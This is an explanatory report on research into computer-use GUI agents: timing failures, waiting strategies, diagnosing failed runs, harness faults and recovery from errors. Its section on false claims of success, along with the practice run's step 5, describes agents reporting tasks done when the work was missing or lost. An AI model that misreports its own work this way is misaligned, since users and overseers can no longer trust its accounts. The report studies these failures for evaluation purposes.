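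The researchers grouped the altered starts by how they changed the task. WorldGUI-Agent, their own agent, succeeded 34.1% of the time when it had to add steps, for example to get back from an unrelated page, and 43.1% of the time after a small change, such as a different tab. When some of the steps were already complete, it succeeded 52.1% of the time, apparently doing worse than from the usual start (67.6%) even though part of the work was done. The exact gap is uncertain because the mix of tasks differs between the groups and the task counts for the three types add up to 504 instead of 500.

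WorldGUI-Agent has a component designed for this situation, which checks the screen before each step of the plan and decides whether to carry out the step, skip it or rewrite it. Removing this check from a version running on GPT-4o lowered success from 22.2% to 17.6% on the altered starts and from 43.2% to 29.7% on the usual ones. The check helps mostly by making the agent better in general, so it doesn't close the gap between the two kinds of start.

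Companies can easily create altered starting states for their own tasks, since the scripts only need to perform a few clicks. For the dissolve task, a script could leave the transition gallery open, select the wrong slide or apply a different transition first. It could also apply "dissolve" but leave the file unsaved, so that the agent only has to notice this and save the file.

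## Acting on screens that change while the agent is thinking

Suppose an agent adding the dissolve transition needs to click a button halfway down the side panel. While it works out where to click, an update notice appears at the top of the panel and pushes everything else down. The agent chose the right button and position for the screen it saw, but its click lands on a different control.

Most agents choose an action from a screenshot taken before they began to reason, and the software keeps running during the seconds they spend reasoning. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and measured an average of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and action, with a range of 3.2 to 13.2. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while the program decides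 what to do.

Temporal disturbances lowered success more than any other category in *RealGUINoise*, but a lower success rate doesn't show where in the step the agent went wrong.

### Four moments and four failures

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, separate four moments: the environment changes, the agent's software observes the change, the decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. Suppose an agent takes a screenshot at 0 seconds, makes its final decision at 6.3 seconds, and its click arrives at 6.5 seconds. With exactly the same delay, it can fail in four ways:

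| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | An error message appears at 2 s and disappears at 4 s, before the next screenshot | Keep watching the screen while the agent reasons |
| Stale | The button moves at 2 s and a new screenshot shows this at 3 s, but the agent still aims from the old one | Let new evidence change the decision before it becomes final |
| Invalidated | The button moves at 6.4 s, after the final decision but before the click arrives | Shorten the delay between decision and click |
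| Late | The agent needs to click an "Undo" button that disappears at 5 s | Respond faster, or prepare the response in advance |

A faster model would make all four less likely, but a newer screenshot can be enough to avoid a stale decision, even if the model is no faster.

The categories overlap when the target disappears. The click on "Undo" is both late and based on an old screenshot. Chen and Wang treat a vanished notification as a late response in one experiment, and as missed or invalidated in another. Asking whether a newer screenshot would have led to a successful action can help in choosing a remedy. A newer screenshot would have let the agent click the button that moved at 2 seconds, but not "Undo".

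### Testing on a screen that doesn't wait

Chen and Wang built a test called ChronotopeGym, which runs each task under three conditions. In Paused, the task stands still while the agent decides. In Live, the task keeps changing, and the action has to be right when the application receives it. In Replay, the agent sees the same changing screens as in Live, with the same timing, but an action that was right for the first screen still counts as correct.

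A fall in success from Paused to Replay would mean that the changing screens confuse the agent, while a fall from Replay to Live means the task moved on before the agent's action arrived.

Each of the five tasks changes something different:

- In Disappearing Notification, the agent has to click a button before it vanishes.
- In Moving Balloon, it has to click a balloon that drifts or jumps.
- In Expiring Authenticator Code, it has to type a four-digit code that may change.
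- In Displaced Button, it has to click "Continue" on a form, where a banner may push the button down.
- In Reversing Trading Signal, it has to buy, sell or wait according to a fixed rule, and the signal may reverse.

Only agents that could do a task in the Paused condition went on to the timing tests, which used 100 trials per condition. One agent, which plans an action and then grounds it in a separate step, had a success rate of 96% in Replay and 29% in Live. It saw the same screens at the same times in both conditions, so confusion can't explain the drop.

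The open model Qwen3.8-27B completed Disappearing Notification in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the button vanished after four. Its success rate also fell from 100% to 0% on Moving Balloon and Reversing Trading Signal, even though its actions arrived before the deadline.

These extremes are partly due to the settings. An agent that always takes about five seconds will miss every four-second deadline and meet every six-second one. The 0% is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would fail in everyday use.

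In a further experiment with the balloon, Chen and Wang kept the model call and the timing of the click the same, and varied only which screenshot supplied the click's position. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, updating the pending click from the balloon's original position to its latest observed position raised success from 0% to 100%, without a faster response.

### Keeping, updating or remaking a decision

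Chen and Wang's controller, Chronotope, applies this idea more widely. It monitors the screen while the model reasons, and checks the model's proposed action against the latest screenshot before making it final. If the action is still right, the controller keeps it. If only a detail has changed, such as a position or a code, it updates that detail. If the action itself is now wrong, it queries the model again.

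The table compares the options for Qwen3.8-27B. Each figure is the number of successes in 100 trials.

| What changes | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
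| Code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button once | 0 | not reported | 100 |

Running the model again doesn't help much when the target keeps moving, because the second decision is also several seconds old when it arrives. At 2 pixels per second, a second call even turned success into failure, though this may be a borderline case in which the second call took slightly longer and the balloon drifted just out of reach. When the screen changes only once, a second call nearly always works, but it more than doubles the response time. An update takes about a thousandth of a second, but it can't help when a buy signal becomes a sell signal, because the agent then needs a different action.

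Chen and Wang acknowledge that the near-perfect results for updating depend on code written for these particular tasks. An office agent would need a general way to find the same button on a changed screen, and it would sometimes pick the wrong one. Updating also worked less well with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which went from 0% to 69% on a balloon moving at 8 pixels per second.

Chronotope also responds faster than Agent S3, an existing agent framework. When both used the same Qwen model, Chronotope's median response time was 85.5% lower. Given eight seconds to respond, Chronotope always succeeded and Agent S3 never did. Given 16 seconds, Chronotope still always succeeded, and Agent S3 succeeded 88% of the time.

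Most of the time saved came from generating less text, which accounts for 61.4 of the 85.5 percentage points. Faster grounding accounts for 16.2 and shorter inputs for 7.1. Agent S3 spent about half of its time writing out checks, analysis and plans, which a one-click task hardly needs. A long expense claim might well need them, so cutting them could make the agent less accurate there.

Some events are too brief even for a fast agent. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, had a model list possible events, with a response to each, while the screen was quiet. When something happened, the model only had to pick from the list. With a prompt that stayed on screen for 0.65 seconds, success rose from 50% to 79% over 42 paired trials.

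On 39 more varied web tasks with deadlines, however, the method solved six and an ordinary agent solved seven. Preparation helped when the model could list the right responses in advance, but failed when a task needed several steps in sequence or depended on a value or position that appeared only later.

### Events that vanish between screenshots

A newer screenshot doesn't help if the important message has already disappeared. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynamicGUIBench, a test built around such missed events. It has 149 tasks in desktop software such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the email program Thunderbird, and scripts change the screen between the agent's screenshots.

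The tasks fall into four categories: interruptions such as a failed login, short-lived information such as the last setting used, changing lists such as an inbox, and actions that depend on a cue in text or video. In one task, a login page briefly shows a cache error and an instruction to click "Refresh". An ordinary agent missed the message and kept clicking "Login".

The best existing agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of the tasks, and OpenAI's o3 completed 8.7%. Vanishing events don't fully explain these low scores, since Qwen3-VL-8B completed only 25.8% of ordinary OSWorld tasks in the same researchers' tests.

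Their own system, DynamicUI, records the screen as video, groups similar frames, and passes the most relevant ones to the agent. It also checks whether each action did what the agent intended, and a separate model reviews progress and advises on what to do next. The additions raised success as follows:

| System | Success |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 15.1% |
| With selected video frames | 17.4% |
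| With frames and progress reviews | 20.8% |
| With frames, reviews and action checks | 22.1% |

The full gain is about ten tasks. The video frames alone account for three or four of them, a difference that could easily be chance. The choice of reviewing model mattered more. The full system used GPT-5.4-mini for the reviews. When Qwen3-VL-8B reviewed its own progress instead, success fell to 11.3%, below the plain agent's. The results for single categories are uncertain too. Liu and colleagues give DynamicUI's success on interruptions as 31.3% in one place and 43.8% in another, which appear to be five and seven tasks out of 16.

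In *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, Li and Shi (2026) report much larger gains on DynaCU-Bench, their set of 100 browser tasks with videos, live dashboards, disappearing notices and speech. Their software samples the screen about three times a second, transcribes speech, and has the model write short notes on what it sees. The success rate rose from 38% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 37% to 57% for GPT-5.4.

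Much of this gain came from changes other than watching the screen. For Claude, 19 of the 44 percentage points came from a better-organized prompt, which included a list of the page's elements. Transcripts also let agents do tasks that can't be solved from screenshots alone, because screenshots don't capture sound. The extra images added only one point by themselves, and ten when the model also wrote notes. With Gemini 3 Flash, they lowered success by 12 points. Results on games generally got worse because the extra processing delayed each action.

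Su, Shao and colleagues later ran the method on 49 of these tasks without sound or the list of elements (*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, 2026). It completed 37.4%, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary agent.

### Slow loading and shifting buttons in ordinary software

Of the five ChronotopeGym tasks, Displaced Button is the closest to everyday office work, followed by the expiring code. In both, the screen changes once and then stays still, so even running the model again would probably work.

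None of the five tasks covers slow loading, where the agent takes a screenshot too soon and mistakes a half-loaded page for the result of its last action. It may then base its next action on an outdated screen. The simplest remedy is to wait before taking the screenshot.

Timing problems are common even in ordinary desktop tasks. On 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, Su and colleagues estimated that an agent using MiMo-V2.6-Flash looked at the screen too soon in 9.6% of its steps. In 17.4%, a screen change made its action invalid before the action arrived. They call all of these actions "stale", including those that Chen and Wang would call "invalidated".

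Most of these problems don't seem to determine whether a task succeeds. Su and colleagues' system, NightWatch, reduced premature looks to 2.6% of steps and stale actions to 8.3%, but success rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, an increase that could be due to chance. The agent can often look again or repeat a click, though this takes time.

The results also suggest that many stale actions begin with a badly timed screenshot. Judging by the number of steps, NightWatch prevented two or three stale actions per task, but it interrupted the agent's reasoning or canceled a click only about once every two tasks. The rest of the improvement presumably came from waiting until the screen was ready. For office work, waiting is probably more useful than following a moving target.

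### Waiting for the screen and checking before a click

The simplest precaution is a fixed pause after every action. OSWorld's official agent scripts use pauses of zero to ten seconds. In *WaitLens*, Ikeura, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared different pauses on recordings of 3,868 actions from app tests at Meituan, a Chinese local-services company. They also tested WaitLens, a small model that repeatedly checks recent screenshots to judge whether a page has loaded.

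| Waiting method | Average wait | Looked too soon |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1 second | 1.0 s | 71.8% |
| Fixed, 2 seconds | 2.0 s | 23.6% |
| Fixed, 3 seconds | 3.0 s | 13.2% |
| Fixed, 5 seconds | 5.0 s | 8.0% |
| Fixed, 10 seconds | 10.0 s | 2.3% |
| Fixed, 20 seconds | 20.0 s | 0.1% |
| WaitLens | 2.2 s | 15.6% |

WaitLens removes 95% of the time that Meituan's 20-second pause spent waiting after the page was ready. Compared with a three-second pause, it saves less than a second per action and checks the screen too soon slightly more often. But a tester can't know the best pause in advance. On four cheap phones with slow connections, half of the pages took more than about seven seconds to load, so a three-second pause would usually have been too short.

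With a 15.6% error rate, an agent taking 20 actions has a 97% chance of seeing at least one unfinished page, if the errors are independent. Ikeura and colleagues used recordings, so they couldn't measure how many tasks would fail as a result.

Another simple rule is to wait until the pixels stop changing. The agent can then act too early if a page pauses halfway through loading, or wait too long because an animated advertisement may never stop. NightWatch instead uses a small model to answer fixed questions about the screen, such as whether it is still loading, whether a dialog has appeared and whether the target is still there. On OSWorld-Verified, tasks took an average of 771 seconds with the pixel rule and 612 seconds with NightWatch.

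Su and colleagues also tested a check that Xu designed, which compares a fresh screenshot with the old one just before each click. If the two screenshots differ too much, the check cancels the click and the agent decides again. The table shows their results with MiMo-V2.6-Flash.

| Method | OSWorld success | Looked too soon | Stale actions | Time per OSWorld task | Success on 49 web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
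| Fixed pause | 66.3% | 9.6% | 17.4% | 666 s | 39.5% |
| Check before each click | 67.3% | 7.1% | 12.2% | 701 s | 33.3% |
| NightWatch | 68.0% | 2.6% | 8.3% | 615 s | 44.2% |

Checking before each click reduced stale actions on the desktop but made tasks about 5% slower. On the web tasks, it did worse than a fixed pause and often canceled clicks over harmless changes, such as a dashboard updating its figures. Xu had reported no false alarms and a delay of under a tenth of a second, but probably on screens that changed less.

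NightWatch's 4.7-point lead over the fixed pause on the web tasks is uncertain, because repeating the test can shift a score by more than that. A fixed pause of the same length scored 39.5% in the first set of runs and 33.3% in a separate set. The pixel rule scored 30.6% in the second set.

For office software, a sensible starting point is to wait until the page has loaded, up to a maximum time, and then check that the target hasn't changed before any click that would be hard to undo. Checking the target avoids most false alarms from changes elsewhere on the screen. It also seems to catch real problems. When Su and colleagues removed this check from NightWatch, the share of clicks whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9% on the web tasks. If the target has moved once, the agent can decide again, but the new decision will also be out of date if the target keeps moving faster than the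 agent can reason.

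## Working out why a run failed

A tester who knows that an agent failed a fifth of its tasks doesn't yet know what to fix. The trajectory, or recording of a run, usually contains the answer. But the most obvious mistake in it may follow from an earlier one, and sometimes the agent made no mistake at all. It helps to read every failed run in the same order:

1. Confirm that the task was possible and that the verdict is right.
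2. Rule out a fault in the harness.
3. Find the first wrong step.
4. Classify that step, and note separately whether the agent missed a later chance to catch the mistake.

In a made-up run to practice on, an agent has to make a presentation program save recovery copies every five minutes instead of every ten.

| Step | What the agent did | What the screen showed next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the program's options | The options dialog |
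| 2 | Went to the page for loading and saving | A box containing "10" |
| 3 | Replaced 10 with 5 | The same box, containing "5" |
| 4 | Clicked the cross in the dialog's corner | The presentation, with the dialog gone |
| 5 | Reported that the interval was now five minutes | No change |

In this program, clicking "OK" keeps the change and clicking the cross discards it. The checker reads the settings file, finds 10 and fails the run.

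### Was the task possible, and is the verdict right?

The tester first does the task by hand on the same machine. If clicking "OK" changes the file to 5 and the checker then passes the run, the task was possible and the checker accepts a correct result. The tester then opens the file from the failed run. It still contains 10, so the "fail" verdict is right.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these runs, the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected the result. In the other seven, the task itself was broken. One task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery, and another sent it to search engines that returned an error and then a captcha. There was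 too little evidence to judge five more runs.

Ten of the 57 OSWorld verdicts were wrong, mostly because the checker rejected valid alternative solutions. None of the 24 verdicts from WorkArena, a test of business software, were wrong. These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks by error rate.

The overall figure is also uncertain. Sampling error alone gives a range of 10% to 22%, and the judges often disagreed. Two AI models labeled every run, and two groups of people labeled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the share of the checker's verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the judge. Without screenshots, the number of runs that the checker had rejected but the models judged successful fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

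If the 15.3% rate also applied to an agent that scores 80%, about three of its 20 failures per hundred tasks would be wrong verdicts. Its corrected score would be about 83%, whether the tester counted these broken tasks as successes or left them out.

The correction could be larger for a strong agent. Every agent fails a broken task, so broken tasks make up a larger share of failures as agents improve on the others. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual check of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on OSWorld-Verified. One annotator found 37 successful runs that the checker had marked as failures, the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. In one of these runs, the agent added a spreadsheet column in position D, but the checker looked only at column C. If the manual check covered one run of each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, correcting those 34 verdicts would add about nine percentage points to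 the score.

Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they couldn't tell how many runs a benchmark wrongly passes. Correcting wrong passes would lower the score again. For the agent at 80%, one wrong pass in 26 would cancel the three-point gain. The annotators in *Agentic Reward Modeling* also checked every run that the OSWorld scripts had passed and found no wrong passes. But in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 web runs that human labelers had counted as successes and disagreed with eight. In one of the eight, the task was to find an item illustrated with a desktop screenshot, and the agent had chosen one with a phone screenshot.

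### Ruling out the harness

For each suspicious step, the tester compares the action the model specified, the command the harness carried out, and the next screenshot. At step 4 of the example, the model specified a click on the cross, the harness clicked there, and the dialog closed, so the harness worked correctly. If the model had specified a click on "OK" and the harness had clicked somewhere else, the fault would be in the harness, and replacing the model might not help.

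Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, looked for such faults in 40 open-source agent applications. They collected about 2,000 issue reports, narrowed them to 208 candidates and confirmed 99 defects. They then searched the other applications for the same mistakes and reproduced each one they found, bringing the total to 335 confirmed failures. Because most of the failures came from this search, the total shows how widespread the faults are, but not how often they cause a run to fail.

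The researchers sorted the failures into eleven patterns. Three examples show how easily a harness fault can look like a mistake by the model:

- UI-TARS-desktop keeps a small transparent status window on top of the desktop. When its agent tried to send a WhatsApp greeting, the click on the send button landed on that window, and the message was never sent. The screenshot had shown the button but not which window would receive the click. The researchers call this a state exposure gap.
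- In autoMate, the model asked to scroll by 200 pixels and the harness scrolled by 500. This is a parameter semantics error, and in a recording it looks like careless scrolling.
- In desktop-agent, the agent pressed Escape to close a dialog. Another part of the harness took the key press for the user's signal to stop and ended the run. This is a lifecycle propagation failure, but it looks as if the model gave up.

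About 87% of the failures produced incorrect behavior, and 119 of the 335 did so without a crash or any other signal that stopped the run. The most widespread pattern, present in 65% of the applications, was a harness that let the agent repeat an action without checking for progress. It is debatable whether this is a harness fault, because a better model would detect the lack of progress by itself.

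Shao and colleagues also built a static checker, a program that reads source code without running it and looks for missing safeguards. In one web agent, it found code that marked each action as completed without looking at the page again. When they tried it on 20 other applications with 112 known defects, it reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real. Its precision was therefore 57.3% (86 ÷ 150) and its recall 76.8% (86 ÷ 112). It did best where the missing safeguard belonged next to the faulty code, and worse where the safeguard could be in another file. Developers can use the checker to find problems before release, but it raises false alarms and can miss defects. A company that buys a closed agent can't run the checker because it doesn't have the source code, so it has to rely on comparing the logs.

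### Finding the first wrong step

In the example, the false report at step 5 is the most obvious mistake, but the agent had already lost the setting at step 4. Annotators for *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started from the visible failure and worked back to the earliest step that introduced a new error, ignoring steps that only carried forward an earlier error. Two annotators went through 204 failed OSWorld runs this way and independently chose the same step 85.8% of the time. They were apparently checking a diagnosis that a program had proposed, which may have made agreement easier.

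Other researchers use slightly different rules. The instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) favor the first step at which the agent had enough information to do better. By that standard, opening the wrong menu isn't an error if nothing on the screen suggested the right one. If an agent keeps repeating a bad strategy, the instructions are to select the step that introduced it. The annotators in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead treated the first unsuccessful attempt as legitimate exploration and counted only the repeats as errors. Two careful testers could therefore pick different steps in the same run, so a team should agree on a rule before it starts.

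Automatic diagnosis is not yet accurate enough to replace a person reading through the run. Zhang and colleagues' debugger inspects selected steps, using screenshots from before and after each one. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found the exact step where the run went wrong in 29.2% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failed runs, and came within two steps in 47.9%. Putting the whole run in a single prompt gave 20.8% and 38.2%.

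Dividing a task into subgoals in advance shortens the search for what went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each dependent on the ones before it. Its guidelines give the example of opening a presentation, adding a slide at the end, changing its title to "Closing remarks" and saving the file under a new name. For every step of a run, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

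If an agent completes the first three subgoals but never saves the file, the tester can start by examining the steps meant to save it. A checker that tests only for the new file would give this agent a zero, the same score as an agent that never opened the presentation. In the recovery-copy example, the first unfinished subgoal would be applying the new interval, so the tester can start at step 4.

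People labeled the original runs, but Wang and colleagues use GPT-5.6 Sol to judge new ones. When judging whether a subgoal was completed, it matched the human labels 94.1% of the time, close to an independent human reviewer's 95.6%. It was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals, scoring 61.9 out of 100 compared with the reviewer's 91.6. Its labels can therefore show where a run stopped, but a person should still check whether the task could be done.

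Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 77.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8%. Each model attempted each task only once, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 finished nearly the same share of tasks, but Sol completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals and Opus 5 only 85.6%. If every task had the same number of subgoals, Sol would have missed about a quarter of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Opus 5 more than half. Opus 5 therefore seems to get stuck earlier.

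The step labels also show which kinds of action cause trouble. For Opus 5, 89.0% of clicks made progress, compared with 73.9% of drags and other pointer movements. For MiniMax M3, an open model, only 39.0% of clicks made progress, so improving its clicking would be a sensible first step.

Runs scored by subgoals still need a check of the final state. A subgoal counts as completed once any step completes it, so an agent could keep the credit for adding a slide even if it later deleted that slide by accident.

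### Classifying the mistake

The label for step 4 depends on why the agent clicked the cross. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that closing the dialog would save the change, this is a planning error. If it was aiming for "OK" and missed, it is a grounding error. Step 5 is a separate error, a missed check, because reopening the dialog would have shown that the interval was still 10. The tester should record both errors, since an agent could learn to check its work and still misunderstand dialogs.

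Dong and colleagues classified the 122 genuine failures in their audit by the earliest decisive mistake:

| Type of failure | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 39.3% | Repeating an action that has no effect (29.5%) |
| Planning | 35.2% | Repeating a plan that doesn't work (16.4%) |
| Execution and grounding | 13.9% | Choosing the wrong target (7.4%) |
| Other or unclear | 11.5% | |

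Repetition of one kind or the other accounts for 56 of the 122 "Verification" runs, stopping too early for eight and missed checks for only four, so the category's name may be misleading. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". The boundaries between the categories are uncertain, since the two AI judges agreed only moderately on the diagnoses.

### False claims of success

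A missed check matters even when it isn't the first mistake, because a false report hides the failure from the user. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 web tasks on normal websites and again on altered ones. One alteration made the page show a success message when the server had saved nothing. In 75% of the failures on altered sites, the six agents that read the page as text declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs declared finished had failed.

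These rates are probably much higher than in normal use, because the researchers designed the alterations to cause trouble, and about one run in six included a fabricated success response. The same alterations lowered people's first-attempt success rate by 10.0 percentage points, compared with an average of 22.9 for the agents. Three agents that worked from screenshots alone failed differently. In 57% of their failures, they never declared the run finished, for example because they were stuck repeating an action.

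False claims are also common without a graphical interface. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that among agents that explicitly signal completion, these claims made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks for coding agents. AI judges often accepted the claims because they treated a confident closing message as evidence.

The recording doesn't always show the final state, which would settle the matter. In the example, no screenshot after step 4 shows the interval, so a judge with only the recording can't tell whether the program saved it. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an automatic verifier that gives no verdict on a requirement when the recording contains no evidence about it. The tester then has to check another source, in this case the settings file.

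### Failures in everyday desktop work

Benchmark designers choose the tasks, so the failures seen in benchmarks may not resemble the ones users meet. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people an agent they could operate with a screen reader. Over three weeks, the participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 Windows applications, including Word, Excel, Zoom and Spotify. The agent ran on GPT-5 and received screenshots and the accessibility tree.

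The agent completed 52.5% of the commands, made some progress on 34.3% and failed completely on 13.2%. On the commands it partly completed, it got through about two-thirds of the required steps on average. Success ranged from 35% in OneNote to 65% in Calculator.

The table shows the most common problems among the 597 unsuccessful commands. A command could have more than one problem. The researchers report dropped requirements and stopping errors as shares of the partly completed commands, but the table gives them as shares of all 597.

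| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a wrong or nonexistent control | 24.6% | Looking for Word's password protection under "Home" instead of "Review" |
| Not finding a hidden path | 21.4% | Stopping at the visible grid when asked for a 15-by-15 table |
| Following a familiar procedure that doesn't apply | 17.1% | Using Word's steps in OneNote |
| Dropping a requirement | 14.9% | Changing the font but not its size |
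| Stopping too early or too late | 12.7% | Adding one new sheet after another in Excel |
| Choosing a default | 11.4% | Selecting "Normal" margins when asked for custom ones |

One failure closely resembles the made-up run. When asked to save a Word file as a PDF, the agent opened the export options and selected PDF but never clicked the final "Save" button. A sighted user might notice the open dialog, but someone who can't see the screen depends more on the agent's report. In another case, the agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins.

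Eight people are too few to represent all blind users, let alone all office workers, and the study covered only English commands and no web applications. The commands were not a random sample of what people need, because the researchers encouraged participants to issue at least ten a day, some participants avoided banking and passwords, and some stopped requesting kinds of task that had failed before. Giving up on those tasks probably raised the success rate. GPT-5 is now an old model, so the types of failure the study found are more useful than its percentages.

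### Why the studies rank causes differently

| Study | Failures examined | Most common label | How the researchers assigned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 122 web and desktop runs | Verification and feedback, 39% | Earliest decisive mistake |
| Zhang and colleagues | 204 OSWorld runs | Reasoning and control, 54% | Earliest new error |
| Kodandaram and colleagues | 597 desktop commands | Wrong or nonexistent control, 25% | Every label that applies |
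| Yin and colleagues | Runs on altered websites | Declared finished too early, 75% | How the run ended |

The first two studies label failures differently, but both found that most failures began with something other than a misplaced click. Zhang and colleagues count misjudged progress as a reasoning error, while Dong and colleagues put much of it under verification. Planning and verification together make up 75% of the failures in the audit.

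The diary study seems to contradict this, but its top category includes controls that the agent invented, whereas the audit has a separate planning category for features that don't exist. The tasks also differed. A single command in Word or Excel needs little planning, but the agent has to find the right control among many. Choi and colleagues likewise found that missed hidden operations were common on the desktop and rare on the web.

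The 75% figure from altered websites describes how runs ended, rather than how they went wrong. The made-up run would count there as declared finished too early, but in the audit it would be a planning or grounding error, depending on why the agent clicked the cross.

To set its priorities, a company needs to label a sample of its own agent's failures rather than rely on any of these rankings. Even then, the most common type of failure may not be the best one to fix. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5.4 where to find the commands it needed, it completed only one more task out of 176. A more direct test is to correct the first wrong step by hand and let the agent continue. In the example, the tester would click "OK" instead of the cross. If the agent succeeds on most repeats of this test and still fails without the correction, the diagnosis is probably right.

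## Returning to a working state after an error

A tester can correct a wrong step by hand and let the agent continue, but an agent working alone has to notice and repair its own mistakes. On a long task, the ability to recover can matter as much as a low error rate.

On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per task. Suppose an agent gets each of 318 actions right 99% of the time. If it never repairs an error, it will complete the task about 4% of the time (0.99³¹⁸). If it repairs half of its errors, its success rate rises to about 20% (0.995³¹⁸). If it repairs nine in ten, only one action in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and the success rate rises to about 73% (0.999³¹⁸).

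Like the calculation for menus, this one treats errors as independent, so clustering would raise the 4%. It also assumes that every step carries the same risk, that one unrepaired error ruins the task, and that repairs always work and take no extra steps. If each repair took five extra steps with the same risk, the 73% would only fall to about 72%, but repairs that did further damage would have a much larger effect.

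The models in the *OSWorld 2.0* tests spent less than 7% of their steps on recovery and repair, which XLANG Lab considers far too little. But the low share doesn't prove neglect, because an agent that makes one error per hundred steps and fixes each one in five steps would spend only about 5% of its steps on repairs. A better test puts the agent in a faulty state and records what it does next.

### Ways to get back

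| Method | What happens | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | The agent works out what went wrong and carries on from the current state | A state from which the task is still possible | Side effects remain |
| Full restart | The harness resets the machine and the agent starts again | A machine that the harness may reset | Correct work is lost too |
| Reset and replay | The harness resets the machine and repeats the recorded actions up to a chosen step | The same, plus software that responds the same way each time | Slow when the error comes late in the task |
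| Checkpoint | The harness restores a saved copy of the machine's state | Control of the machine and a copy from before the error | Remote services keep their current state |
| Browser back or application undo | The program reverses a recent step | A program with such a command | Covers only what the program recorded |
| Model-based recovery | The agent clicks and types its way back | Ordinary access to the interface | The agent has to know what changed |

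*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that organizes a folder as asked but overwrites files the user wanted to keep. With reflection alone, the agent could finish the task without restoring the files. Resetting the machine would bring them back, but nobody can reset a live website, and few people would let an agent reset their computer. The browser's back button doesn't help with most desktop work, because web tasks make up only 12.7% of OSWorld and 21.3% of WindowsAgentArena, a similar test on Windows.

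After a rollback, the agent also needs to remember why it went back. If the harness restores both the machine and the agent's history to step 40, the agent has no record of its mistake at step 41 and may repeat it. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts.

Restoring an old state can also destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, edited a text file, simulated a colleague's later edit, and then tried to undo the first edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions kept it in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, and the merge procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

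### Why a matching screen doesn't prove recovery

Suppose an agent asked only to add a slide transition opens the program's options by mistake, changes the interval between recovery copies from ten minutes to five, and clicks "OK". It then notices the mistake and returns to the presentation. The screen looks the same as before, but the settings file now contains 5 instead of 10. A harness that compared only screenshots would wrongly record the agent as having recovered.

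Git is a tool that tracks versions of files. Waghmare and Sufi found that its documented way to undo a commit (a saved version) restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress.

Bang and colleagues therefore consider an agent to have recovered an earlier state if the same actions would lead to the same results from the current state as from the earlier one. In the example, opening the options and reading the interval would give 5 in one state and 10 in the other, so the agent has not recovered.

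Nobody can try every possible action, so their test, RETRACE, uses one sequence that is known to work:

1. An agent attempts ordinary benchmark tasks. The harness replays the actions of each successful run three times and keeps the run only if all three replays succeed.
2. The harness replays the run up to a chosen step, which becomes the target state. The same model then receives instructions to go off course, usually for one action in the short version of the test and up to five in the long version.
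3. The agent has up to ten steps to return to the target state, depending on the experiment. The harness then replays the rest of the original run.

Recovery counts as successful if the replay completes the task and the restored screen closely matches the target screen.

The test can still miss hidden damage. It catches the changed interval only if the remaining actions depend on it or the task's checker tests for it. If the agent had deleted an unrelated file, the replay would still succeed.

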